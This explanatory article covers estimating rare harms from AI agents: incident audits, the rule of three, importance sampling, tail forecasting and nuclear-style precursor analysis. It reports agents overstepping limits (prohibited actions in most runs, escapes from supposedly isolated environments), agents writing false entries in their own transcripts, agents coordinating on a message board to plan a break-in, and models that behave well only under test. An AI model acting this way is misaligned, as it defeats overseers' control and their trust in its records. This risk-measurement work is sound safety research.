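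These experiments concern the quality of decisions, but a related effect, hindsight bias, applies directly to probabilities. According to Baron and Hershey, Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who knew how a story ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't know. An assessor who knows that the maintainer refused the code would therefore probably overestimate how likely the refusal was.

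It can still be right to learn from an outcome. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. If you don't know how many cards in a deck are red, you learn something about the deck from each draw, but you learn nothing if you know it is an ordinary deck and you replace the card each time. Similarly, one refusal is informative only if we don't already know how often maintainers refuse.

Suppose an analyst considers it equally likely that maintainers are strict, refusing malicious code 99% of the time, or lax, refusing it half the time. The chance that a maintainer accepts the code is then the average of 1% and 50%, or 25.5%. After one refusal, the probability that maintainers are strict rises from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.50), or about 66%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 17.4%. The refusal justifies a lower estimate, but not the near-zero figure that a company would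 reach if it treated the refusal as proof that the system works.

People appear to make this kind of mistake with near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from failures that chance helped to avert than from obvious failures. In one of their experiments, all participants saw data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option.

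The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied responses to situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took it as a sign of resilience, underestimated the danger and made riskier choices. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took it as a sign of vulnerability and were more willing to protect themselves. This paper shares two authors with the earlier one, so it does not independently confirm it.

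Both interpretations easily fit the blocked deletion. The company could accurately seem resilient if the report says "the server rejected the command", or vulnerable if it says "one old setting saved every customer record". The alarming version can also mislead, for instance if the company had two working backups.

### What the records on agents leave out

Analysts could rely less on intuition if they had good records, but the published records on AI agents are missing most of what a probability requires. In his audit of 22 agent incidents, Bouke separates the agent's behaviour from the strength of its surroundings. The chance that an agent exceeds its limits on a given attempt is:

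e = a × b

Here, a is the probability that the agent tries something outside its limits, and b is the probability that the attempt takes effect. Two experiments that Bouke cites show why both are needed. In one, agents tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in success. In the other, they tried in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%). The agents in the second experiment look far safer if only successes are counted, but they attempted prohibited actions slightly more often. If a company moved them to an environment with weaker controls, more of those attempts could succeed.

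An analyst cannot estimate either a or b from the incident reports, because they do not give the number of attempts before the successful one or the number that a barrier stopped. In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agent had an open route out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, which is consistent with a high value of b.

Other omissions make it hard to decide which events are alike. Nine of the reports leave unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, and five do not record whether it tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, tried to abort its task, failed because of a misconfiguration, and then tried to give up seven more times. A record of outcomes alone would not distinguish it from an agent that never tried to stop.

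The number of attempts an agent can make also affects the rate. If the probabilities stay constant, Bouke gives the chance that an agent exceeds its limits within K attempts as:

(e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where h is the chance that the run ends on a given attempt for any reason, such as success, a safe stop or a breach. Suppose that an agent can make ten attempts and is equally likely to finish its task properly or exceed its limits on each one. If both probabilities are 1%, about 9% of runs end in a breach. If both are 10%, about 45% do. With unlimited attempts, the figure would be 50% in either case. A published breach rate therefore means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the agent had.

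Laboratory tests could supply the missing numbers more easily than incidents can, but they rarely do. Bouke also examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. None published all the data required to use his model. The audit has weaknesses. Bouke chose questions that suit his model, and a second reader agreed with only 55% of his answers about whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. In most of those disagreements, one reader inferred an answer and the other recorded it as unknown, so they mainly confirm that the reports are unclear.

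Even complete records might arrive too late. Bouke's list includes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, 98 days after the incident. Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts to stop occurred in January, but Anthropic didn't publish them until September, by which time its newer models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had also been involved in incidents.

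An analyst who wants a large sample therefore has to combine data from different models and assume that they behave alike. A newer model might stay within its limits more reliably or be better at getting past barriers, and the analyst cannot tell which from the old records. The reference-class problem applies here too, because relevant data on the current model is scarce, and adding data from other models makes the sample larger but partly out of date.

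### One number or a range?

With so little evidence, stating a single probability may not be justified. Some think a rational person should always express uncertainty in precise numbers, even if those numbers are subjective. Others think weak evidence justifies only a range or set of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise probability.

The practical argument for a single number is that decisions require one. Suppose an extra backup would cost €2,000 a year and would prevent the €5 million loss of the customer database. The backup is worth buying, on average, if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 2,500 a year. Whether or not the company buys it, it will be acting as if the probability were above or below that threshold. A precise forecast is also easier to check, because if a forecaster often gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen.

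There is also a theoretical argument for using a single probability instead of a range. If a person's probabilities are the prices at which they would either buy or sell a bet, and those prices break the rules of probability, someone can offer them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Defenders of ranges can reply that nobody has to buy and sell at the same price. A cautious person might buy a bet only at a low price, sell it only at a high one and refuse everything in between, without exposing themselves to a certain loss.

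The main argument for ranges is that a single number does not show how much evidence supports it, as the example of the strict and lax maintainers illustrates. The table gives three analysts' estimates of the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The analysts start with different opinions and see the same refusal.

| Initial belief that maintainers are strict | Chance before the refusal | Chance after the refusal |
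| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 41.2% |

One refusal is not enough to show which analyst is right. A range of 4% to 41% makes that obvious, but a reader could mistake "17%" alone for a figure based on thousands of attempts.

The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 how unknown probabilities can affect choices. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No single probability for black can justify both preferences. Supporters of precise probabilities regard holding both as a mistake, while supporters of ranges regard it as a sensible response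 to missing information.

A range of probabilities may not settle a decision. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of losing its database between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a backup is worth buying at the upper end of that range but not at the lower end. The company then needs a further rule to decide, such as preparing for the worst case. In practice, following that rule means using the upper end as a single estimate.

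The ends of the range are also judgements. The analysts in the table began with beliefs between 10% and 90%, but the evidence did not require those limits. If we allowed every possible starting belief, the range would run from 1% to 50% both before and after the refusal, so we would have learned nothing from it.

For agent incidents, it is usually better to publish a range, with the assumption behind each end stated, than a single number. Readers who need one number can choose it from the range, but they could not work out the range if given only that number. The company may not need a single number if the whole range lies above or below 1 in 2,500. If the range includes 1 in 2,500, testing the existing backup would probably help more than arguing about the best estimate.

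## What do tests without harm show about rare harm?

Tests without harm put an upper limit on the plausible rate of harm, but that limit is high unless there are very many tests. After n independent harm-free tests, the rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The British testers found no resulting harm in their 122 runs of July 2026, but by this rule the rate could still be as high as 1 run in 41. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million harm-free runs. Importance sampling and tail extrapolation can estimate much smaller probabilities with far fewer runs, but they need extra assumptions, and researchers have mostly tried them on generated text rather than on agents that use tools.

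### The rule of three

Suppose every run has the same probability p of causing harm, and no run affects another. A single run is then harm-free with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all harm-free with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the luckier the testers must have been to see no harm. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean series would have a chance of exactly 1 in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

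Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 122 runs, the rule gives 2.5%, and solving the equation exactly gives 2.4%. The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early clinical trials, gives a formula for any confidence level. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7.

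The bound means that if the rate were above 2.4%, fewer than 1 in 20 such series would be clean. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 2.4%. People sometimes use the bound as an estimate of the rate, which it isn't. When a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale, regulatory guidance tells companies to assign it a frequency with the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effect look more common than it is. If the side effect never occurred in the trial, the rule gives 1 in 100 for a trial of 300 people and 1 in 1,000 for a trial of 3,000, though the drug may be equally safe in both cases.

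### Best estimates from a clean record

A best estimate, rather than a bound, requires starting with an opinion about the rate, called a prior, and revising it based on the runs. Two common choices are the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. If h of n runs are harmful, the average estimate is (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2) with the uniform prior and (h + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1) with the Jeffreys prior.

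| Record | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No harm in 122 runs | 1 ÷ 124 = 0.8% | 0.5 ÷ 123 = 0.4% |
| Harm in 10 of 122 runs | 11 ÷ 124 = 8.9% | 10.5 ÷ 123 = 8.5% |

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary harmful run and one imaginary harmless run to the record. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each. The choice between them makes little difference when the record contains ten real harms. When it contains none, the imaginary harm is the whole numerator, so the uniform prior gives an estimate about twice as high as the Jeffreys prior does. More harmless runs would lower both estimates but leave that ratio about the same.

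*Distribution-free Bayesian analyses with the DFBA statistical package* classes both as low-information priors and advises people to choose the prior that represents what they know. Neither fits an agent very well. The uniform prior, for instance, means that before any tests we expect harm in half of all runs.

The 2.4% bound also has an implicit prior. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* shows that when testers find no infected animals, the exact bound matches the one a Bayesian would reach by starting from the belief that every animal is infected, which makes it cautious. The Jeffreys prior gives a 95% bound of about 1.6% for the same 122 runs, but intervals based on it can contain the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. The cautious figure is usually the better one to quote when deciding whether to release an agent.

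### What a strong claim costs

The table shows how many clean trials a company needs for a given bound at 95% confidence, and how long the invented company would take to collect them at 20,000 agent tasks a year.

| Upper bound on the harm rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 20,000 tasks a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 18 months |
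| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 150 years |

Suppose the company gets through a year without losing its customer database. The bound is then 3 losses in 20,000 tasks, or three losses a year. The company had judged the risk to be 1 in 1,000 a year, and it would need about 3,000 years without a loss to confirm that from its own record.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. Human driving in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. By the rule of three, that excludes only death rates more than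 about 200 times the human rate.

Measuring a rate takes much more driving than putting a bound on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can support a useful claim about them.

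*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same difficulty in software. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But if an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for some number of hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

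A strong prior could make up for limited testing, but it needs evidence of its own. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand essentially has to believe the claim before the test starts. A developer's good record gives little support for that belief. If all eight of a developer's earlier products met the requirement, and we knew nothing else, the chance that the ninth does so would be 9 in 10, which is far too low to support a claim of one in a million.

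The limit on what anyone can show about software varies with the system, the available evidence and the amount of testing that someone will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* because some readers thought the earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

### Why agents fit the rule badly

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble later use, that the system stays the same, and that someone would notice any harm. Tests of agents often violate all four assumptions.

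**Shared tasks and flaws.** If an agent gets through a task safely once, it will probably do so again, so the second run adds less information than a run on a new task. Likewise, one wrong permission setting can make every run in an environment safe or every run dangerous. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

m is the number of runs in each group, such as runs of the same task. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs in a group are no more alike than runs from different groups, and 1 if all runs in a group end the same way. Suppose a company runs 50 tasks 20 times each and ρ is 0.3. The effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 6.7, or about 149, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 2%. Running the same tasks 100 times each would increase the effective size only to about 163, whereas running 250 tasks 20 times each would increase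 it to about 746.

The British testers ran a single challenge 122 times. If ρ is again 0.3, their runs provide about as much evidence about cybersecurity tasks in general as three independent runs would. The 2.4% bound applies only to that challenge with that mix of seven models.

Nobody can calculate ρ for harm from a record with no harms in it, because every run has the same result. A tester could instead estimate ρ from a more common event, such as an action outside the agent's limits, and assume that harm clusters in a similar way. There is some reason to expect clustering. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs written by separate teams for the same purpose tend to fail together because some inputs are difficult for all of them.

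**Test conditions can differ from deployment.** Suppose a company completes three million clean tests, but 1 in 100 of its real tasks are of a kind that the tests left out. Every one of those tasks could cause harm, so the guaranteed upper bound on the rate of harm in real use is about 1 in 100 rather than one in a million. Real use can also be safer than the tests. The British testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the same models might do less harm with the filters on, though it is hard to say how much less. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

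**Model updates.** Koopman (2025) points out in a mailing-list post (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that every software update to a self-driving car, and every change in its surroundings, potentially invalidates the experience collected before it. If the invented company's agent gets a new model each month, each version completes only about 1,667 tasks. A month without harm then gives a bound of 1 in 556, compared with 1 in 6,667 for a year without harm on one model. The company can pool the months only if it assumes that no update made the agent worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an update meant to fix a fault can reduce reliability by any amount if the fix is bad, and that running the software for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

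**Harm that nobody notices.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for a drug's adverse effects when a study reports none. If testers notice only a fraction d of harms, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). For the 122 runs, the bound would double to about 5% if the testers caught half of all harms. If their checks could not detect a certain kind of harm, the runs would give no bound on it.

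As computing gets cheaper, this becomes a larger share of the problem. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought simulation had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether people could trust the test environment and the program that judges each result. The incidents of 2026 give reasons to doubt both. Anthropic did not know that a partner's test environment was connected to the internet, and some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own transcripts. More test runs would not have corrected either problem.

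### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event common in the tests and then corrects the count. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the invented company's tasks mentions a database by an ambiguous name, and that the agent deletes live data in a tenth of those. The true rate is 1 in 100,000, but the company doesn't know that. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write a set of tests in which half the tasks have an ambiguous name.
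2. Run 200 tests. The agent deletes live data in 10 of the 100 ambiguous tasks and in none of the ordinary ones.
3. Give each deletion a weight, which is the real frequency of such tasks divided by their frequency in the tests: 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2 = 1/5,000.
4. Add the weights and divide by the number of tests: 10 × 1/5,000 ÷ 200 = 1 in 100,000.

This estimate is based on only ten deletions, so it could easily be off by 30%. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures in image classifiers and language models, calculates that ordinary sampling needs about ten million runs to estimate a probability of this size to within 10%.

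The weakness is in the half of the tests that looked safe. Suppose the agent also deletes live data in 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks, for a reason nobody has thought of. 100 ordinary tests would have a 90% chance of missing this, in which case the company would report 1 in 100,000 when the truth is about 1 in 1,000. If the tests did include one such deletion, it would have a weight of about 2, and the estimate would jump to 1 in 100. The method works well only if the tests cover every common way the harm can happen.

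In a language model, the tester usually doesn't know which inputs are dangerous and has to search for them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as Python code and Spanish words, and estimated how often the model would choose a particular token (a word or word fragment) next. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they knew from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

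They compared four methods:

- Independent-token importance sampling uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input affects the output, to make helpful tokens more likely at each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling changes an input one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
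- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's internal state on each run into two parts, treats them as independent and recombines them. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
- Gaussian logit difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads the probability off the curve's tail.

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than the decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on guessing the same number every time. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, independent-token sampling did better on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

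Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a measure that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety work. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 points, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. However, the scores make the methods look slightly better than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so the researchers adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A company testing for an event it has never seen has no known probabilities to fit a curve to.

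The decomposition method may still be useful where searching fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would still give an estimate of that output's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found faults in both approaches. Importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and returns zero, which is a worse error for a safety decision than the decomposition method's tendency to overestimate rare events.

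### Closer to agents

An agent can also do something rare on an ordinary input, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often these random choices lead to a bad result on a fixed prompt. The method alters a copy of the model so that it produces the event often, then weights each output by how likely the original model was to write it. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of altering the model. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

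The paper's motivating examples include agents that delete production databases, but its experiments used GPT-2 and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. The events were features of short texts, such as whether a certain token appears. Extending the method to an agent's whole run would be difficult because the weights multiply. If the altered model makes each token 1% more likely than the original does, the weight after 1,000 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

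Other recent methods have different trade-offs. According to Yang and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* changes the model's internal activations and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful outputs with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It first needs examples of the harmful output, which are hard to get if the output is very rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) modifies whole outputs step by step, guided by a score. Yang and colleagues tested that method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, and it did not find any.

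Testers can also split a rare event into steps. An event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous stage has happened, and a tester can measure a probability of 1 in 10 in relatively few runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, without altering the model. They repeatedly pause partway through the outputs and shift their sampling to the ones that seem most likely to reach the event, judging by the model's internal state. To copy this, an agent tester would need an environment that can be saved and restarted mid-run with its files and accounts intact.

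### Extrapolating from the tail

Tail extrapolation uses tests in which nothing bad happened but some came closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom worked at Anthropic, begin with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a single refusal hides a probability of 1 in 1,000. Their method has five steps:

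1. Collect some hundreds of queries of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
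5. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

A straight line in these units means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

| Query | Elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst of 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | Measured |
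| Worst of 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Worst of 10,000 | 10^−2.7, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Worst of 100,000 | 10^−1.8, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harm, but the forecast shows the risk rising quickly.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. In one set of experiments, they used up to 1,000 queries to forecast whether models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances across as many as 500,000 queries. In another, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that assign the model a role) and forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answer to a multiple-choice question. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits one curve to all the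 queries instead of only the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so 1 means wrong by a factor of 10 and 2 by a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, dangerous instructions | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
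| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, multiple-choice questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a bad choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail method was also less likely to give false reassurance, because it underestimated the highest probability in the first row 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method. The very small errors for multiple-choice questions are less impressive than they look, because a question with two answers often gives large probabilities, which leave little room for a large error in powers of ten.

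An average error of 1.7 means that forecasts of the worst query were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. But Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is therefore fairly reliable most of the time but occasionally very inaccurate, and a company with only one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the inaccurate ones. Because the line depends on just ten queries, the company can check the forecast with little extra work by repeating the exercise on a fresh set.

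*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses importance sampling to measure the risk of each query, then extreme-value theory, the mathematics behind the tail method, to forecast the worst risk among queries it has not tested. Its 7,725 queries are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so they contain less independent information than 7,725 unrelated queries would. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning agents to make their tail risk easier to forecast.

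### Failures of a new kind

Extending the line is justified only if the queries in deployment come from the same population as the test queries, and if the worst ten test queries already follow the pattern of the worst queries in a million. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, and they acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model. Their longest forecasts covered roughly a thousand times as many queries as their tests, while deployed models answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has checked whether it does.

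The deeper assumption is that the worst cases are more extreme versions of cases already seen. Suppose 1 in 50,000 documents contains a phrase that makes an agent delete everything it can reach, and that no similar phrase has any effect. A test with 1,000 documents has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the line through the ten riskiest documents would be the same whether or not the phrase existed. In use, the company would still meet the phrase about twice in every 100,000 documents.

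Software is prone to failing without gradual warning. Littlewood and Strigini note that programs usually fail because of a specific, non-obvious combination of events, rather than because some identifiable stress gets too high. An engineer, by contrast, can load a bridge until it bends and predict roughly when it will break. Language models are partly an exception, since the straight lines that Jones and colleagues found show that some failures become more likely gradually. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility of a model that looks for signs of a test and behaves well only when it finds them. Such a model would not show this gradual warning.

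The forecaster also has to name the behaviour in advance. Before July 2026, a company could have forecast how often its agents would delete files or reveal passwords. It would probably not have thought to measure how often hundreds of agents would set up a message board and use it to plan a break-in.

This problem affects the rule of three less because the rule makes no assumption about how harm comes about. After 1,000 clean, representative runs, the bound of 3 in 1,000 covers the hidden phrase, the message board and anything else the testers would have recognised as harm. A forecast of one in a million from the same runs covers only the named behaviour, and only if the extrapolated line holds. A company that publishes such a forecast should therefore print the bound of 3 in 1,000 next to it.

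## How can near misses be turned into a probability of serious harm?

The most developed method is precursor analysis. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident, and the analyst estimates how likely the remaining steps were to follow. American nuclear regulators have done this since 1979. They calculated that a corroded reactor in Ohio had 6 chances in 1,000 of damaging its core within a year. The same calculation can be done for an AI agent, but in the example below the result more than triples if two barriers share a weakness, and rises fivefold if someone relabels four near misses as minor incidents. The method also assumes that near misses and severe accidents have the same causes, and the evidence for that is better in some industries than in others.

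### The nuclear programme

The first large study of reactor risk, completed in 1975, estimated accident probabilities from the failure rates of individual systems. A review committee then urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse real events in the same way. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) dates the resulting Accident Sequence Precursor programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The programme's reference outcome is damage to the reactor core. Core damage does not always release radiation, because the concrete building around the reactor may hold it in.

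The analysis uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and splits at each safety system into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. In a simplified tree, the backup generators fail to start 1 time in 100, and a steam-driven pump then fails to cool the reactor 1 time in 50. Given the loss of power, the probability of core damage is 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. A real tree has many more branches, and the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

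According to Sattison, the first trees covered four starting events: a loss of the main water supply, a loss of outside power, a small leak of coolant and a broken steam line. The analysts took most branch probabilities from operating records. They divided a system's observed failures by the number of times it had to work, in tests and in real events. They also allowed for the chance that operators would notice a failure and fix it.

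The analyst scores a real event by treating whatever failed as failed and giving everything else its usual chance of failing. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two measures. If the event included a starting event, such as an emergency shutdown, the score is the conditional probability of core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing set off an accident sequence, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage while the fault lasted. A fault that would have kept a generator from starting for three months can therefore count as a precursor even if the plant never needed the generator.

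An event with a score of at least 1 in a million is a precursor. At 1 in 1,000 or above, it is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The precursor threshold is higher for some starting events, so that routine shutdowns do not crowd out the serious cases. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire and the reactor shut down. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) scores this event at 6 in a million but does not count it as a precursor, because the threshold for such events at Waterford is 18 in a million.

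Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the first screening removed 141 of them before full analysis. Analysts found nine precursors among the other 24, and an inspection revealed a tenth that no report had covered. From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors. Hunter calculates that two of them account for about 65% of the risk from all 74. Counting all 74 equally would give those two less than 3% of the weight, so a company that tracks only its number of near misses could overlook most of its risk.

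### Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is from the Davis-Besse plant in northwestern Ohio. In February 2002 an inspection found three leaking nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. The steel around one of them had corroded through, leaving only a stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant over about 16.5 square inches. That nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. Nothing had yet burst, but GAO (2004), the US Congress's watchdog, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

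The plant found two more faults later that year. After a large leak, the emergency pumps have to draw spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building and send it back through the reactor. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump, and even a little debris in the water would probably have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before the discovery. The path that contributed most to the result has three main steps:

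| Step | Probability at Davis-Besse | Usual value in the NRC's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large leak occurs within the year | 0.03 | 0.000005 |
| The sump blocks | 0.2 | 0.00005, with no recovery |
| Operators fail to recover from the blockage | 0.8 | Included above |

Multiplying the three gives 0.0048, or nearly 5 in 1,000. Smaller leaks and other paths bring the total to 6 in 1,000.

Some of these figures are judgements. Nobody knew how large the cavity had been a year earlier, so the NRC asked experts to estimate it and simulated how the corrosion might have grown. The 0.2 for the sump is the middle of a range of reasonable estimates. The result ranged from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 100 when the analysts varied the leak probabilities, and from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100 when they varied the sump probabilities. All these results are above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the uncertainty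 does not affect the classification.

The faults were much more dangerous together than separately. A separate NRC process, which rates one fault at a time, had rated the lid at 1 in 10,000 or more, the debris between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the pumps between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. When it published the preliminary result of the combined analysis, the NRC (2004) explained that the figure was far higher because all the faults existed at the same time. A weak lid makes a leak more likely, and a leak is harder to survive if the sump is blocked.

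### The same calculation for an agent

Take an invented agent that attempts something outside its limits in 0.004 of its tasks, or 4 in 1,000. A permission check lets 0.1 of those attempts through, an automatic monitor misses 0.2 of the attempts that reach it, and a breach causes serious harm with a probability of 0.05. If the barriers fail independently:

0.004 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000004, or 4 harmful events per million tasks.

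In a million tasks, the agent makes 4,000 attempts. The permission check stops 3,600 and the monitor stops 320. The other 80 are breaches, and 4 of those cause harm.

The probability that each attempt ends in harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. On the NRC's scale, all 4,000 attempts would be significant precursors. An AI company would need its own thresholds, because the NRC's suit an extremely costly outcome. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, estimate that a core-damage accident that might involve a large release costs society around $100 billion on average.

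The tree also gives a use to events that did no harm. A company that counted only harm would have four events to learn from in a million tasks. With the tree, it can estimate the permission check's failure rate from 4,000 attempts and the monitor's from 400. If it then improves the monitor so that it misses half as many attempts, it can forecast that harm will halve, without waiting for another million tasks. (For a barrier that has never failed, the record gives only an upper bound, such as the rule of three.)

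### Counting one path several times

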